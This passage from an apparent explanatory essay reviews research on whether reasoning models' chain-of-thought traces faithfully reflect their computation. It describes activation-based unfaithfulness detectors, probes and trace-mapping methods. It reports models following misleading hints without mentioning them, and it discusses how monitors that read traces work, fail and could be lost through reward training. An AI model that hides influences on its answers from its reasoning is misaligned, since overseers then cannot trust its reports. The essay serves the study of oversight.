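Even careful discussions can confuse a raw trace with its summary. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine "We have released the chain of thought" for the unit distance problem, but OpenAI had released a rewritten summary. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give commercial reasons for withholding raw traces but still charge customers for the hidden tokens. The companies can run all five tests on their own models, while everyone else has to rely on their reports or study models with downloadable weights, which may behave differently.

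### Comparing the text with the network

With an open model, researchers can compare a trace with the activations behind it. The simplest way is to compare how early a probe and a reader of the text can each identify the final answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, ordinary probes applied to one token at a time did little better than chance on long traces, because the relevant information was at different tokens in different traces. Probes that combined activations from the whole trace so far worked much better, and on easy questions they identified the answer well before it was clear from the text.

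This comparison concerns only the answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to compare the steps as well. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, uses circuit tracing, which maps the chain of causes behind a token. Tracing every token in a long trace takes too much computation, so the detector first picks a few tokens in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and a different choice would have changed the rest of the sentence or what followed it. In "So Ann does not come", it would probably pick "not".

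The detector then traces the circuits behind these tokens and compresses each sentence's circuit into a vector. It makes a second vector for each sentence by averaging the network's activations over the sentence's tokens at one middle layer. Each set of vectors forms a graph with one node per sentence. The first graph represents the circuits, and the second is meant to represent the displayed text. Both graphs link consecutive sentences and sentences with similar vectors. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two graphs, which is large if the nodes or the links don't match well.

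Shen and colleagues tested this on traces from Llama-3.1-8B in FaithCoT-Bench. Accuracy was 69% on logic questions and between 77% and 78% on algebra, biomedical questions and questions about common misconceptions, the best results among the methods they compared. However, annotators labelled 68% of the logic traces and 77% of the algebra traces faithful across the benchmark's four models, so a detector that labelled every trace faithful would be nearly as accurate on both. CIE-Scorer is more useful than such a detector because it finds many of the unfaithful traces.

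Tracing only selected tokens cut the number of traced tokens by 62% to 69% and roughly halved the memory needed, compared with an earlier method that traces every token. The earlier method ran out of memory on two of the four sets of questions. But a reasoning trace three times as long would cancel the memory reduction, and Llama-3.1-8B doesn't write traces as long as a reasoning model's. Nobody has shown that the method is practical for a trace of several thousand words from a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

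The score is also only an indirect measure of whether a trace's text matches the network's computation. The "external" graph comes from the network's own activations, so the detector never compares the circuits with what the words mean to a reader. Training adjusts both sets of vectors so that the distance is small for traces labelled faithful and large for the others. A large distance therefore means a trace resembles those annotators rejected, for whatever reason. If they tended to reject wrong answers, the detector may have learned to reject them too. It also transferred poorly between algebra and the other subjects, which would be surprising if it measured a general mismatch between text and computation.

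In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a newer detector that expresses the internal evidence in words. They start from pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one not. They divide each trace into five equal parts and calculate how the two traces' activations differ at each layer. Then they use the Jacobian lens to find the words that best match the difference. On one dataset, activations for faithful traces aligned more strongly with words such as "provided", "statement" and "assess". A simple classifier then scores new traces by where such words appear in the network, how strongly, and how this changes.

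The researchers report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. Their detector averaged about 74% across five question sets. It scored highest, 85% to 88%, on traces where a model had followed a misleading hint, and lowest, 62% to 64%, on biomedical questions.

But many of these activations came from a different model than the one that wrote the trace. Ten models wrote the hint traces, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote some of the others. Wang and colleagues fed the finished traces to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and recorded those models' activations. The activations may show that a derivation seems disconnected from the question, but they can't reveal a calculation that GPT-4o-mini did but left out of its trace. When one model writes the trace and another reads it, the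 detector is closer to evaluating the text than to testing its faithfulness.

Long traces are a problem for this method too. It always divides a trace into five parts, so each part of a 1,000-sentence trace covers 200 sentences, and one false step would barely change the average. Two of the detector's three kinds of measurement became less accurate on the longer traces.

There may also be no single internal sign of unfaithfulness. When Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on FaithCoT-Bench, the probes could distinguish faithful from unfaithful traces in Llama only when the answer was wrong, and in Qwen-2.5-7B only when it was right. Probes trained on artificial examples, in which models were told to answer first and justify the answer afterwards, didn't work on the human-labelled traces. Those trained on traces in which the model followed a hint without mentioning it sometimes worked.

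### Mapping many traces at once

The prediction account's reading rule needs different tools, because nobody can read a thousand traces and remember what they have in common. Researchers have compressed collections of traces by splitting each trace into short pieces and grouping the pieces that mean the same thing. For example, "So Ann does not come" and "Ann is out" would go in one group. Each trace then becomes a path from group to group. In one experiment with 1,000 traces per problem, an average trace of 316 tokens became a path through 33 groups.

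Grouping similar pieces can easily put unrelated remarks together. "Ann is out" resembles "Ann is out of the question", which resembles "that is out of the question". If every similar pair goes in the same group, the first remark ends up with the third, which isn't about Ann. The researchers avoided most such errors by requiring each piece to resemble all the others in its group.

The maps were tested on how well they could predict, from the beginning of a trace, how often the model would go on to answer correctly. They did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro given 20 complete traces, and better than comparing the traces without grouping them. None of the methods did very well, and always predicting 50% beat several of them. Still, the maps kept some useful information in about a thirty-fifth of the space.

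A coarser map groups whole strategies. For the dinner puzzle, these could be settling Ann first, settling Cal first, or trying all eight guest lists. Such a map could show that a remark about the host makes one strategy more common, which no single trace would reveal. But it can't show whether the answer in a particular trace depended on the lines before it, because a model whose answers didn't depend on anything it wrote could still produce a tidy map. Maps are more useful for choosing which lines to test, since a line that appears in nearly every successful trace is a good candidate for removal or reversal.

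### Should anyone read traces at all?

Kambhampati and colleagues would rather people stopped looking for meaning in traces. They argue that any resemblance to human reasoning could fade with further training on reward. In experiments they cite from their own group, models trained on traces with deliberately wrong steps gave more correct answers than models trained on correct traces. In another of the group's studies, DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering traces were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the least interpretable.

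Their most practical objection is that traces can lead people to trust wrong answers. In a further study by the group, people saw answers they could not check, with or without a trace or a summary of one. The traces and summaries made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg had raised a similar worry about judges, who might rely on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from checking the solution itself, ideally with an independent program. They make an exception for the commands a model sends to other software, because these must mean something outside the model.

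Checking the solution is clearly better when it is possible. Anyone can check "Ben and Cal" against the four rules without reading the trace. Melanie Mitchell similarly told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, a Google system that predicts protein shapes, is useful although nobody knows exactly how it makes its predictions. But Mitchell also wants a right answer to come "for the right reason", because many answers can't be checked. No program can verify that a model rejected a job applicant fairly. Checking one solution also gives little indication of whether the model will solve the next problem.

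The study of trust shows that people shouldn't take traces at face value, which is also why the five requirements exist. An investigator who tests the lines may still learn something from them. Because faithfulness is a matter of degree, Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. The trace of a long multiplication could meet that standard if altering any carry changes the digit it should, even if the same model's explanation of why it liked a résumé does not.

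A trace can also be stronger evidence when it mentions an influence than when it doesn't. Suppose that a hint determines 10% of a model's answers, and that the trace mentions the hint only in those cases. Suppose also that it does so 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did in the best-known test. A mention then proves that the hint mattered, but the absence of one lowers the probability only from 10% to 7.7%. With a mention rate of 90%, it would lower the probability to 1.1%. A monitor that looks for mentions can therefore be useful even when the mention rate is far too low to justify trusting a trace that contains none.

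The disagreement affects how developers train models. Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers optimise traces purely for accuracy, even if the traces became unreadable or consisted of vectors instead of words. On their view, developers would lose nothing, because the traces' apparent meaning was never reliable. If traces do provide partial evidence, this training would remove a way of catching some kinds of misbehaviour.
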